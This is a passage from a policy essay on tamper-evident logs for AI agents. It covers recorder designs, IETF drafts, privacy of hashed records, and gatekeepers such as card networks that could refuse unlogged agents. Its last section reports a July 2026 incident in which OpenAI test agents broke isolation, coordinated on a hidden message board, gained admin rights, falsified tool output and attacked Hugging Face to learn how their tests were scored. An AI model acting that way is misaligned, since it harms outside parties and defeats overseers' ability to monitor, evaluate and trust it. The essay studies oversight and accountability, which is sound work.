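The designer of a recorder also has to decide whether to make the agent wait until each entry is safely on disk. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) measured how this wait affects speed, using software that checks AI requests against a policy and returns a signed receipt for each decision. When the software acknowledged decisions before writing them to disk, it handled 27,193 requests a second with a median delay of 0.14 milliseconds, but a crash could erase an acknowledged decision. When it waited for the disk write, it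 handled about 242 requests a second with a median delay of 16 milliseconds.

A 16-millisecond delay would hardly affect an agent that waits seconds for each reply from a model. The limit of 242 records a second would matter much more for a gateway that serves thousands of agents. Going from four workers to eight doubled the delay without raising throughput, because the software writes records one at a time to keep them in order. Writing records in groups, as the newer certificate logs do, would probably raise the limit but make each record wait longer.

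Beshane's receipts work somewhat like SCTs. A customer who keeps a receipt can later challenge the operator to produce the matching log entry, so the operator can't quietly drop it. But a request that bypasses the policy check produces neither a receipt nor an entry.

*Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) tries to prevent agents from bypassing the log by making them act through the recorder. In its system, PunkGo, agents on a personal computer submit their actions to a central program, which rejects anything outside their permissions and logs the rest in a Merkle tree. PunkGo handled about 400 actions a second with a median delay of under 1.3 milliseconds, and an inclusion proof in a log of 10,000 entries took 448 bytes. If an agent has no other route to files and the network, it can't use them without being logged.

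PunkGo does not defend against someone with full administrative rights, who could stop the program, edit the stored entries and rebuild the tree. On a personal computer, that person is usually the owner. The owner may learn from the log what the agent did, but the log would not be strong evidence for anyone in a dispute with the owner.

### One standard and several drafts

The most general proposal is already an IETF standard. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2026), in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, extend the idea of Certificate Transparency to any signed statement. The standard came out in June 2026 and is known as SCITT, for Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust. It works as follows:

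1. An issuer signs a statement, such as a list of the components in a program.
2. The issuer sends it to a transparency service, which checks it against a published policy, much as a certificate log checks that a certificate leads to an accepted root.
3. The service adds the statement to an append-only log and returns a signed receipt that contains an inclusion proof.
4. Anyone who knows the service's public key can check the receipt without contacting the service.

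The receipt is stronger than an SCT because it proves that the statement is in the log, while an SCT only promises inclusion. The service doesn't need to understand the statement, and the issuer may encrypt it. Birkholz and colleagues write that transparency "does not prevent dishonest or compromised Issuers, but it holds them accountable". That claim is reasonable for a software package, which other people can take apart and compare with the statement, but less convincing for an agent's past actions, because an auditor may have nothing left to check the statement against.

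SCITT covers software supply chains and leaves the format of agent records to others. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to define one. Its format has five types of entry: messages, tool calls, tool results, reasoning, and system events such as a change of permissions. A record also names the model and its provider, and can name the program that did the recording. The producer signs the whole record at the end of the conversation or at set checkpoints.

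According to the format's draft, a valid signature doesn't make the contents true, nobody can detect changes made before signing, and an agent that controls its own recording can omit or falsify entries. The draft is right, so slides for an IETF meeting were wrong to advertise the format as "Cryptographic proof that recorded = actual behavior". These limits are worth remembering when a vendor offers "verifiable" logs.

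The format's formal definition also makes the time of each entry optional, along with the identifier that connects a tool call to its result, and it allows the list of entries to be empty. A company could therefore produce a correctly signed record that conforms to the format and contains almost nothing. This flexibility helps it accommodate existing agent products, but a mandate that adopted the format would have to specify which fields are compulsory.

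The architecture by Kühlewind and Birkholz covers how such records fit together, and defines records for conversations, actions, delegation and changes of permission. In one example, a user asks for a cheap flight. The user's agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. The delegation records would show what each agent asked the next to do, and so whom to ask for a refund.

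For stronger evidence, the architecture offers two optional checks, which a deployment can use separately or together. One is registration with a SCITT service, which proves that a record existed in a certain form by a certain time. The other is remote attestation, in which a device provides signed evidence of the software it was running when it made the record. Only attestation addresses whether the recorder itself was genuine, but even a genuine recorder misses events that don't reach it.

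*AGTP Transparency Log Protocol* (Hood, 2026) applies the design of Certificate Transparency more literally, as part of AGTP, a proposed protocol for agents. The log must accept five kinds of event: the creation and revocation of an agent's identity, and the agent's suspension, reinstatement or deprecation. None of these describes anything the agent did. In the invoice example, the log could show that the agent existed and was in good standing, but it would contain nothing about the payment.

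The platform that manages the agents signs the entries and runs the log, and nobody else may submit entries. As Hood argues, this prevents an agent from forging or omitting its own history, but the platform can still forge or omit that history. Certificate Transparency avoids this arrangement by requiring SCTs from at least two log operators. Hood leaves the rules for independent witnesses to a later version.

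As written, the AGTP draft also has the circular dependency that precertificates solve. The log entry for a new agent must contain the agent's identity document, whose hash must equal the agent's ID. But the platform is supposed to put the log's receipt into the document before calculating the ID, and it can't get the receipt until it has made the entry. The log would need to accept a version of the document without the receipt, as certificate logs do.

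Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, offers a simpler format in which each record contains the hash of the previous one and signatures are optional. Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, and drafts lapse after six months unless the authors renew them. By early December 2026, the proposals stood as follows:

| Proposal | Latest version | Status |
|---|---|---|
| SCITT | June 2026 | IETF standard |
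| Conversation records | February 2026 | Individual draft; its expiry date of 29 August has passed |
| Auditing architecture | September 2026 | Individual draft; expires in March 2027 |
| AGTP log | May 2026 | Individual draft; its expiry date of 27 November has passed |
| Agent Audit Trail | August 2026 | Individual draft; expires in February 2027 |

Supporters of a common approach asked for an IETF session as a step towards a working group on auditing agents, but the IETF declined on 6 July, according to the page for Kühlewind (2026), *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*. A mandate written now could require SCITT receipts by name, but there is no agreed standard yet for what an agent record should contain.

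### Publishing hashes instead of contents

An agent's log may include private email, medical questions, passwords and trade secrets. Most of the proposals therefore put a hash of each record in the public log, as evidence that the record hasn't been altered, while the operator keeps the record itself under access controls.

Bindschaedler and colleagues also encrypt each event with its own key. An auditor who needs three events out of a thousand receives three keys and can't read the rest. The auditor decrypts each event, hashes it and checks the result against the published tree. This assumes that the operator cooperates. If a court forces the operator to hand over the key for a whole batch, whoever receives it can derive the key to every event in that batch.

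A hash can also reveal the original value when there are few enough possibilities to try them all. Suppose a log publishes the hash of each payment amount up to €5,000. There are only 500,000 possible amounts in whole cents, so a laptop can hash them all in about a second and look for a match. Beshane warns about fields like this. The usual remedy is to add a long random value to each record before hashing it and to keep that value secret.

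Even well-protected hashes show when an agent was active and roughly how often. If several companies see the same task number, they can work out how large the task was and who took part. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest encrypting the number for the auditor or using a different one with each service. But different numbers make it harder for an auditor to find missing entries by matching a bank's records with an agent's. A mandate would have to give someone the ability to link the numbers.

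The people involved can still use hashes to make some checks. If the bank has the payment order and the random value, it can compute the hash and ask for an inclusion proof. It could do this for every agent payment it receives and report any that are missing from the log, without showing the orders to anyone else. The manager could do the same for approvals.

Outsiders can check very little with hashes alone, though. Andrew Ayer found the CrossCert certificates, and Wayne found Fina's errors, by searching other people's entries, which they could not have done with a list of hashes. If an agent log restricts who can read it, it will therefore depend much more on those readers' skill and independence, and outsiders will have little chance of noticing what the readers missed.

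Restricted readers also depend on the operator to keep the contents. A hash proves that a record existed, but nobody can reconstruct the record from it. An operator who wanted to hide something could delete the file and keep the hash, and the log would still pass every test. Outsiders couldn't distinguish this from scheduled deletion of personal data. To make the difference visible, a mandate could set a minimum retention period, treat earlier loss as a violation, and require someone else to hold a second copy. The conversation-records draft recommends keeping records for at least 12 months.

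### How much there would be to record

Let's Encrypt issues ten million certificates on a busy day and has a 54.4% share of the total, so all authorities together probably issue about 18 million new certificates a day. Storing one copy of each would take roughly 100 GB a day at the 2018 average of about 5.6 KB per log entry.

The calculation for agents has to start from assumptions. We assume that agents worldwide carry out 100 million tasks a day, with 50 recorded events per task, and that 10,000 organisations operate them. We also assume that a protected record takes up 512 bytes, as in the Agent Flight Recorder, and that the full contents of an event take up 20 KB.

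| What goes into the log | Entries a day | Compared with certificates | Data a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every new certificate, once | 18 million | – | 100 GB |
| A short record of every agent event | 5 billion | About 270 times as many | 2.6 TB |
| The full contents of every agent event | 5 billion | About 270 times as many | 100 TB |
| One hash for each task | 100 million | Between 5 and 6 times as many | 51 GB |
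| One hash for each operator every hour | 240,000 | About 1% as many | 0.1 GB |

The number of tasks is a guess. If it is ten times too low, every agent row except the last grows tenfold. The comparison between the rows is more reliable. Sending every event to public logs would produce about 58,000 entries a second and require about 240 copies of Beshane's software if each copy waited for the disk. Anchoring every event on a blockchain at the measured price would cost $115,000 a day in batches of 100 events, or about $1,150 a day in batches of 10,000.

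One hash per task would average about 1,200 submissions a second, which is much closer to what certificate logs already handle. Several logs would have to share that load, because one of the newer certificate logs ran into trouble at between 100 and 400 submissions a second. Hourly hashes would take very little storage, but each operator would have up to an hour to rewrite its records before submitting a hash that would reveal later changes. Hashing once per task has the same weakness when a task is long. A purchasing agent may run for weeks, so it would need regular checkpoints.

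Publishing fewer hashes doesn't reduce the work of reading. If software flagged only one event in 100,000 and a person spent five minutes on each flagged event, five billion events a day would keep about 520 people busy for eight hours. A certificate monitor can discard nearly everything by looking at the domain name, but an agent's harmless and harmful actions may use the same tool with slightly different details.

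A rule could reduce the volume of logs by requiring full records only for consequential actions, such as payments, deletions, messages to outsiders and permission changes. It should define these actions by the tool or service involved, because if the agent or its operator decides which actions are consequential, the most important one may be missing from the log.

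## Finding a party that can refuse an unlogged agent

A mandate for agent logs can work as the certificate rule has only if transactions must pass through a party that, like the browser, can refuse those without proof of logging. The browser case suggests six conditions: there are few such parties, they already have the power to exclude, the proof arrives with the transaction, the check is automatic and takes little computation, suppliers can comply, and the requirement starts on a set date.

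Card networks nearly meet these conditions, but only for purchases, and no candidate meets them for agents in general. Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) calls the web's certificate system, with its public logs, the closest precedent for making anonymous parties accountable. It adds that "no equivalent exists today for the client side", meaning the programs that visit websites.

### Websites that check signatures

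Many agents work through websites, and some websites can already recognise them by a cryptographic signature. The technique is called Web Bot Auth. The IETF has an active working group on it, according to the IETF's *Web Bot Auth* page. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe how it works:

1. The agent's operator publishes its public keys at a web address.
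2. The agent signs each request with the matching private key and includes the address.
3. The website fetches the keys and checks the signature.
4. If a request has no signature, the website may refuse it and ask for one.

A valid signature shows that somebody with a key from that address signed the request. It doesn't show who runs the agent, whether the agent is harmless, whether anyone authorised the request, or whether anyone has logged what the agent did. An operator with a bad reputation can abandon the address and start again at another.

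The design could carry a log receipt, because a website can ask the agent to add and sign extra fields. But the default signature may cover only the website's name, so someone who copies it can attach it to a different request to the same site until it expires, which the draft recommends should happen within 24 hours. The signature also omits the body of the request, which usually holds the contents of an order form, unless the agent adds a hash of the body. A logging rule would have to make these optional protections compulsory, or an operator could log a harmless request and use the receipt for a harmful one.

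*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 prominent agents and found that only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. Seven of the 30 published stable names and network addresses that a website could check, and six presented themselves as ordinary Chrome users. By April 2026, Cloudflare listed OpenAI, Google, Amazon's cloud business and itself among the companies that sign requests from their platforms.

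Content networks, which deliver web pages and filter traffic for many websites, do much of the checking. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* requires a "signed agent" to act mainly for end users, run on a platform that signs its requests, and comply with Cloudflare's policy. Cloudflare could change that policy to require a log receipt. Each website's owner would still decide what to do about agents without one. Akamai's *The new reality of automated traffic* describes a similar arrangement, in which customers choose whether to allow, challenge, delay or block verified bots. Chrome's engineers, by contrast, made one decision for more than two billion installations.

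A shop that refuses an agent may lose the customer using it. Google's *reCAPTCHA and Web Bots Agents* (2025) argues that websites want users to reach them, including through agents, and that anti-abuse systems get in the way. Shops that refuse agents will also lose more customers as agents become more common. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, reports Cloudflare's view that blocking stops working once most traffic comes from agents.

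Nobody has published a good figure for how close that point is. PPC Land reports that, by Cloudflare's measure, automated systems made 57.4% of requests for web content in June 2026, but that includes search crawlers and every other kind of bot. If agents are still a minority, a website can demand receipts from them more easily now than in a few years.

Cloudflare now also lets websites block one abusive account behind a shared agent without blocking the agent's other users. In October, Cloudflare's *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (2026) announced regular checks on whether verified bots respect site owners' preferences and slow down when asked, because identity alone doesn't guarantee good behaviour. Digiday reports an estimate by the analytics company TollBit that 30% of AI bots' page fetches in late 2025 ignored explicit instructions in a site's robots.txt file. Unlike logs,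 Cloudflare's checks need no cooperation from the bot's operator, but they cover only what a website can observe from outside.

### What an agent's ID should identify

Web Bot Auth identifies whoever controls a web address, and that may be a company with millions of users. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposed a separate ID for each instance of an AI system, roughly one user's chat session. The same model can behave very differently in two sessions, for example if an attacker has hijacked one. The ID would link to information such as past incidents, the system's documentation, and any other agents the instance had created.

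Such an ID is reliable only if an attacker cannot alter it in transit, forge one in a trusted company's name, or attach a genuine one to a different agent. Log receipts need the same three protections. The third is the hardest to provide, since an operator may have thousands of genuine receipts to choose from.

In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues recommended only limited experiments, beginning where an AI system could have a large effect, such as in financial transactions or contact with people. They suggested that services might slow down systems without IDs but should still let them in, so the paper supports identifying agents more than refusing them. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) likewise proposed attaching identifiers to selected outputs, such as purchases.

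In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, a later paper with some of the same authors, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) went further and suggested that a certification system could warn others away from agents that lack certain safeguards, much as browsers flag insecure websites. But they also noted that a service that deals with both agents and ordinary software can't easily demand IDs, because ordinary software has none. One remedy is a separate channel for agents, with faster or simpler access in return for identification. They considered this urgent, since agents that learn to use human interfaces well will have less reason to use a separate one.

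TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices, often did not do the checks it claimed to do, and one study found that certified sites were less trustworthy than uncertified ones. A log receipt could attract bad operators in the same way if the public took it as a sign of good behaviour.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) raises the more basic objection that the law can influence AI agents only if it divides them into units that match their goals. Session IDs might not match goals, since several sessions could pursue one goal and a single session could start many subagents. The objection is stronger against punishing an agent than against logging it. An investigator can join the records of several sessions afterwards, but banning one session's ID achieves little if the same system can continue under another.

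Others worry about privacy and power. In *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, Rescorla and Barnes (2026) propose a system that lets websites separate wanted from unwanted traffic without tying a request to a particular sender. This would protect users, but an investigator could no longer trace a suspicious request to the operator's log. Cloudflare describes a trilemma in which a system can have only two of decentralisation, anonymity and accountability. Requiring agents to keep logs gives up some anonymity, which is easier to defend for large purchases than for reading the news.

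### Card networks already approve agents

Visa and Mastercard have more control than websites, because a purchase with one of their cards goes through their network. Visa's *Security and Trust* describes a vetting process called "Know Your Agent". It also describes digital tokens that replace the card number and work only for an authorised agent. The agent signs its requests, and merchants or their content networks check the signatures against Visa's registry of approved agents, according to VentureBeat.

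Mastercard also lets only verified agents start transactions under its scheme. It sends the merchant details of what the customer wanted, including the contents of the basket, the spending limit and how long the permission lasts. These details can serve as an audit trail in a dispute. *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026) introduced an addition called Verifiable Intent, which Mastercard developed with Google. PPC Land describes it as a tamper-resistant record of what the user authorised, aligned with Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2).

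These schemes check more than identity, but they record what the customer permitted rather than what the agent did. Such a record could prove that a customer allowed an agent to spend €120 on running shoes without revealing that the agent chose the shop because of an instruction hidden in a web page. As described, none of the schemes makes a purchase depend on a receipt from an independent log.

The payment rules for AI agents are still changing, so this is a good time to add one that requires logs. Visa released a framework for automated buying on 18 April 2026, according to *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026). In August, *Rain, Visa, Mastercard form agentic AI standards group* (Adams, 2026) reported that about two dozen companies had joined together to standardise authorisation and risk management for agents' purchases. PayPal's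 terms for a new type of agent payment took effect on 23 November, according to *PayPal Sets Virtual Card Rules for Agentic Commerce* (PYMNTS, 2026).

### A log receipt for every agent purchase

Suppose a card network decides to accept agents' purchases only with a log receipt. It handles 10 million such purchases a day, worth €40 on average. Buying the running shoes would work like this:

1. The customer signs a permission to spend up to €120 on running shoes within two days.
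2. The agent chooses a pair for €95. Its operator writes a short record containing the permission, the shop, the price, the agent's token and a hash of the task's full history.
3. The operator sends a hash of this record to two logs run by different organisations. Each log adds the hash to its tree and returns a receipt with an inclusion proof.
4. The operator sends the record and both receipts to the card network and asks for a one-time payment code.
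5. The network checks that the receipts match the record, that the record matches the purchase, and that nobody has used the receipts before.
6. If everything matches, the network issues the code and the shop can charge the card. Otherwise it refuses.

Networks already supply one-time codes for cards that use tokens, so shops and banks would need few changes. The network would receive the short record but not the customer's conversation with the agent.

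The load looks manageable. Ten million purchases a day is about 116 a second. At a peak of five times that rate, with two receipts each, the logs would receive about 1,160 submissions a second. Since one static certificate log struggled at 100 to 400 a second, a cautious network might use 12 logs that each handle about 100 submissions a second. Receipts would take under a second on average if the logs worked the same way.

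The rule could start in stages, using the date on which the network issued the agent's token:

| From | Purchases covered | If a receipt is missing or faulty |
|---|---|---|
| July 2027 | All agent purchases, as a trial | The purchase goes through and the operator gets a report |
| January 2028 | Those over €500 | The purchase goes through, but the operator bears the loss in a dispute |
| July 2028 | Those over €500 with a token issued since this date | The network refuses |
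| January 2029 | All those with a token issued since this date | The network refuses |
| January 2030 | All agent purchases | The network refuses |

If tokens last no more than a year, the last exempt ones will have expired by January 2030. The exemption would also be safer than Chrome's, because the network issues the tokens itself, so an operator can't backdate them. Card networks often change their rules on fixed dates. For example, Marqeta (2026) lists new codes for digital commerce that Mastercard planned to introduce worldwide on 23 October 2026.

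The trial matters because customers can't click past a refused payment as they can a browser warning. In September 2018, 0.5% of the connections covered by Chrome's logging rules failed to comply. The same failure rate would block 50,000 purchases a day, worth €2 million. If the network earns 0.2% of each purchase, it would lose only €4,000 a day in fees, while shops would lose most of the €2 million in sales. The network can therefore afford to refuse, but it should expect complaints from shops.

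Visa already runs a programme in which banks test agent payments with live cards and real merchants. A similar programme could find faulty receipts, and faults in the receipt format, before the network starts refusing unlogged agents. Chan and colleagues warn that a poor protocol is hard to replace once everyone depends on it. Their example is the internet's main routing protocol, which lets any network claim a route it doesn't have. In 2008, a Pakistani provider trying to block YouTube at home accidentally took the site offline worldwide, yet networks have been slow to adopt a verifiable version of the protocol.

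The rule would largely solve the problem of missing entries for purchases made with agent tokens, because the network has a record of every payment it approves. An operator might split a €900 order in two to stay below the early threshold, but the network could detect this by adding up the purchases made with each token.

The rule would do much less about false or misleading entries. An agent deceived by a fake shop would get its receipts as easily as any other, and the operator could still falsify the history behind the hash. Payments are also a small part of what agents do. If agents carry out 100 million tasks a day with 50 events each, as assumed earlier, 10 million purchases would be one event in 500.

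### Five other candidates

Operating systems are best placed to monitor agents on a user's own device. A phone's operating system can withhold permission to control other apps, so its maker could grant that permission only to agents that use an approved recorder. App stores have less direct control because they review an app before release and don't monitor each action it later takes. Neither would be able to monitor much of what the 13 business platforms among the Index's 30 agents do, because those platforms mostly run on remote servers.

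Twenty of the 30 agents support the same protocol, MCP, but registries of agent tools can't act as gatekeepers because they are only directories. An agent that knows a tool's address can connect without looking it up, so removing a tool from the registry makes it harder to find without blocking any calls. The server behind each tool could require a receipt, but those servers have many different owners. The Index also notes that companies often promote their own connectors over open MCP servers.

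Model providers are a stronger candidate. According to the Index, most agents from non-Chinese companies without their own frontier models rely mainly on GPT, Claude or Gemini. A provider could require each request to include a receipt for the agent's previous steps, and refuse to generate the next step without it. This would cover far more of an agent's work than a check on payments. But a provider that acted alone could lose customers quickly, since nine of the 30 agents explicitly let users choose between providers.

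Cloud hosts could require logging in their contracts, but they would have trouble enforcing it. A host sees machines and network traffic, most of it encrypted, and may not know which programs are agents. Chan and colleagues suggest that auditors could check whether a host runs only agents that have passed safety standards. They add that this might not work if many users modify and deploy their own agents.

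Large buyers can refuse a supplier whose agents keep no verifiable logs, and can demand access to the full records before they renew a contract. *IDs for AI Systems* says that large companies could put strong pressure on suppliers this way. Checking the records would be slow and need people, but it could cover business agents that never touch a public website. An insurer could refuse to pay claims without log receipts. That costs the insurer little and gives the operator a reason to keep logs, although the refusal comes after the harm.

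| Candidate | What it can check now | Agent actions it sees | Cost of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Websites and content networks | The signature on a request | Requests to their own sites | Lost visits and sales |
| Card networks | The agent, its token and the user's permission | Card purchases through approved agents | Lost fees, complaints from shops |
| App stores and operating systems | The app, its developer and its permissions | Many actions on the device | Complaints from developers and competition authorities |
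| Tool registries | The listing for a tool | None directly | Little, but refusal has little effect |
| Model providers | The customer's account | Prompts, replies and requested tool calls | Customers move to another provider |
| Cloud hosts | The customer's account | Machines and traffic, seldom the content | Customers move to another host |
| Large buyers and insurers | A supplier's contract and records | Whatever the supplier must disclose | Fewer suppliers, or lost premiums |

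None of the seven has a standard behavioural receipt to ask for, because the industry hasn't agreed what an agent record should contain. Operators therefore can't yet comply with a common rule. Any of the seven could introduce one by date once a format exists. The other four conditions separate the candidates more clearly:

| Candidate | Few gatekeepers | Proof can arrive with the action | Cheap automatic check beforehand | Power to exclude |
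|---|---|---|---|---|
| Websites and content networks | Few networks, many site owners | Yes | Yes | Yes, but each owner decides |
| Card networks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| App stores and operating systems | Yes | Only through the operating system | Partly | Yes, less so on desktop computers |
| Tool registries | Partly | No | No | Only from the directory |
| Model providers | Yes, for now | Yes, for earlier steps | Yes | Yes |
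| Cloud hosts | Partly | No | No | Yes |
| Large buyers and insurers | No | No | No | Yes, usually at renewal |

### Agents that pass as people

A website can't avoid Chrome's logging check by posing as something else, but an agent can avoid a rule for agents by appearing to be a person, because people don't need receipts. It might run in the customer's browser, log in with the customer's password and type an ordinary card number at the checkout. PPC Land notes that the Comet and Atlas browsers, which have built-in agents, look like ordinary browsers to a website, and that standard server records don't show whether a person or an agent was in control. The Index found that Browser Use markets its agent as able to get past anti-bot systems and browse "like a human".

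Websites can look for signs of automation, such as inhuman speed, but even a small error rate can block many real people. Suppose a shop gets a million visits a day, 50,000 of them from agents posing as people. A detector that catches 95% of these agents and wrongly flags 1% of people would block 47,500 agents and 9,500 people, so one in six blocked visitors would be a real person. Blocking all automation would also block benign uses. PPC Land reports that the security company HUMAN found rates of benign and malicious automation within half a percentage point of each other in 2025.

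Websites could also ask every visitor for proof of good standing. In June 2026, Cloudflare announced that it was working with Chrome, Edge, Firefox and Shopify on anonymous tokens that show a visitor's traffic isn't malicious. The three browsers have about 77% of the market, according to TechRadar. But an agent in a person's browser might use that person's token. A stricter test, such as proof of an approved device, would exclude people with old or unusual equipment. Cloudflare proposes to stop if the web starts admitting only devices from approved manufacturers.

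Card networks can discourage agents from posing as people without detecting every case. Mastercard already advertises better approval rates for agents' tokens. A network could also ask for a fingerprint or face scan when a purchase with an ordinary card number looks automated, so that using a token and getting a receipt would be easier than posing as a person.

A rule also has to define an agent purchase. *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* (Sataua, 2026) reports that shoppers still hesitate to let agents spend their money, and four of the agents in the Index ask for approval at high-risk steps such as payment. If the customer's final click made it a human purchase, many operators would keep the click so they could skip the receipt. Covering any purchase in which an agent chose the product or filled in the order would be safer, although the network would depend on the operator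 to declare the agent's role honestly.

### Models on private machines

Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run an agent without a model provider or an outside operator. According to Chan and colleagues, no intermediary can monitor a locally run agent, so the best evidence may come from reports by the people and services it deals with. If the agent runs on a rented machine, the host can close the account but probably can't read the agent's instructions.

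The agent still needs other people's services for many tasks. A shop or card network can demand a receipt from a private agent as easily as from a commercial one, if it recognises the agent. An honest hobbyist would need a free, simple way to comply. *IDs for AI Systems* suggests a service for private agents modelled on Let's Encrypt, which made certificates free and automatic. A similar service could accept hashes from private agents and return log receipts.

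The receipts would be weaker evidence, though, because the machine's owner controls the recorder and could log events that never happened. Gatekeepers could accept such receipts for small purchases and ask for more evidence for large ones, such as a record from a second party. Refusing private agents altogether would be simpler, but it would force everyone to use a few large companies' agents, and a determined fraudster would still pass an agent off as a person.

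### Gatekeepers with agents of their own

The web already has conflicts of interest, since Google ran a browser, a certificate authority and certificate logs at the same time. They may be worse for agents because the market is younger and the gatekeepers want to win it. Visa released a new version of its own agent wallet in November, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Uses Payment Credentials to Verify AI Agents* (2026). Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) describes tools the company sells to websites to admit agents or charge them for access. PYMNTS's *Card Networks Use B2B Payments to Write the Rules for Agentic Commerce* (2026) argues that the most valuable position in business payments is shifting to whoever decides what agents may do.

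A gatekeeper could use a logging rule against its competitors by accepting only its own logs, approving rivals slowly, or exempting its own agent because it already holds that agent's records. Chan and colleagues similarly point out that a dominant company could design IDs so that competitors' versions don't work. Nemethi (2025), in *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, accepts that signed requests are the right long-term basis for accountability but complains that Cloudflare has put itself in charge of deciding who gets in.

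The opposite danger is that a company that sells agents will be too lenient to refuse its own when their receipts fail. Google closed its own Aviator log to new certificates after the log missed a deadline, but that log was mostly an expense, while an agent may be a major source of income.

A mandate could reduce both risks by requiring the gatekeeper to treat its own agents like everyone else's, accept any log that passes a published test, and publish how many transactions it refuses from each operator. At least one receipt should come from a log that neither the gatekeeper nor the agent's operator runs. A second gatekeeper with its own list of logs would also help, as Apple's list did for certificates.

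### How far refusal could reach

The case for a chokepoint is strongest for actions that need something scarce from an established institution. An agent can't pay by card without the card network, and it usually needs a telephone company to call a stranger. These institutions already check who their customers are, can cut them off, and keep their own records, which can be compared with an agent's log. *IDs for AI Systems* picks out payments and contact with people for similar reasons. A log that covered only these actions would miss nearly everything an agent did but include many of the actions that can seriously harm other people.

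One argument against a general chokepoint is that an agent usually needs only one route to finish its task, so the most lenient gatekeeper effectively sets the rule. With browsers it is the strictest, because a public website has to work in every major one. If Visa requires receipts and Mastercard doesn't, the agent can use the other card. If both require them, it may be able to pay by bank transfer or stablecoin, or type in the card number as a person would. As with browsers, each gatekeeper that joins makes evasion harder, but the last few matter much more for agents.

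Voluntary refusal made logging nearly universal for certificates, but this difference makes it unlikely to do the same for agents. It is still worth trying for card payments, where two companies cover much of the market and could start on the same date. Logging might spread further if the three largest model providers jointly refused unlogged agents, but their customers could respond by running open-weight models themselves.

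An agent can also take some of the most consequential actions without an outsider's permission. It can delete its operator's files, change its code or train another model without signing in to a website or paying anyone. If the operator also built the model and owns the machines, no outsider can refuse an unlogged agent.

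## Requiring logs where no outside party can refuse

AI developers use agents inside their own companies, largely on machines they control. When such an agent edits a file or starts an experiment, there is no bank or website involved that could ask for a log receipt. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes an early attempt by an outside group to assess the risks from these internal agents. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, access to their most capable internal models for the assessment.

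An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 shows how much can happen before any outsider can refuse anything. OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent tries to break into software through a known flaw. Tens of thousands of agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they installed software from a shared internal repository, and some noticed each other's activity there. According to Greenblatt, about 1,200 agents turned part of the repository into a message board on 8 July and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over the next few days. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to find out how the tests were scored.

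The attack began on 11 July, and Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July. It could do so only because the agents had reached its systems. No outside party could have stopped the three days of preparation inside OpenAI.

### Six days with OpenAI's transcripts

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the incident with two METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits between 29 July and 16 August, and published their findings on 26 August. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

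OpenAI chose the period to be examined, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed to seven questions. These covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, and whether they worked together or hid their actions. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The agreement excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the company's plans for fixing it. It also excluded the message boards that agents had used during training since May, and the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

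OpenAI also supplied the evidence. The investigators could ask for data but couldn't retrieve it themselves from the company's systems. On their first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Each transcript recorded one agent's actions and reasoning. After the investigators pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI ran a simpler search for agents that had used the main message board. That search produced 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had, and brought the total to about 1,300.

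The investigators tested whether the larger set was complete by picking 100 messages from the board at random and looking for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that they had the vast majority of the relevant activity. This check resembles comparing a bank's records with an agent's log. It is weaker because both records came from OpenAI, and because an agent that only read the board would have left no message to trace.

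Agents could have changed the board's messages before OpenAI copied them on 20 July, because by the 19th they had gained administrative rights over the machines that ran the repository. The investigators thought this unlikely but couldn't rule it out. If OpenAI had logged the repository's entries in a hash tree and sent each hour's tree head to an outsider, the investigators could have checked whether anything written before 19 July had changed since.

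Hashes wouldn't have restored what was missing from the transcripts, though. Many lacked short stretches, often because an agent's working environment had been reset, and some contained tool output that agents had falsified. None had timestamps for individual actions, and OpenAI said it couldn't add them with the time and computing power available. The investigators had to estimate when each action happened, then check their method against exact times for 20 tool calls.

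Most transcripts were also too long for people to read, and many ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process). The investigators therefore gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. They had trouble checking the agents' work because both the transcripts and the agents' analyses were often hard to interpret.

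OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published findings. A private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They also acknowledge that they didn't want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions and describe OpenAI as forthcoming.

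The inquiry is good evidence of what the agents did between 7 and 13 July, and the public would probably know much less without it. But the agreement excluded the question of how often such things happen at OpenAI, so the inquiry is poor evidence on that. An investigator who needs the company's permission can't insist on asking the questions it would least like to answer.

### Evaluators with a desk at the company

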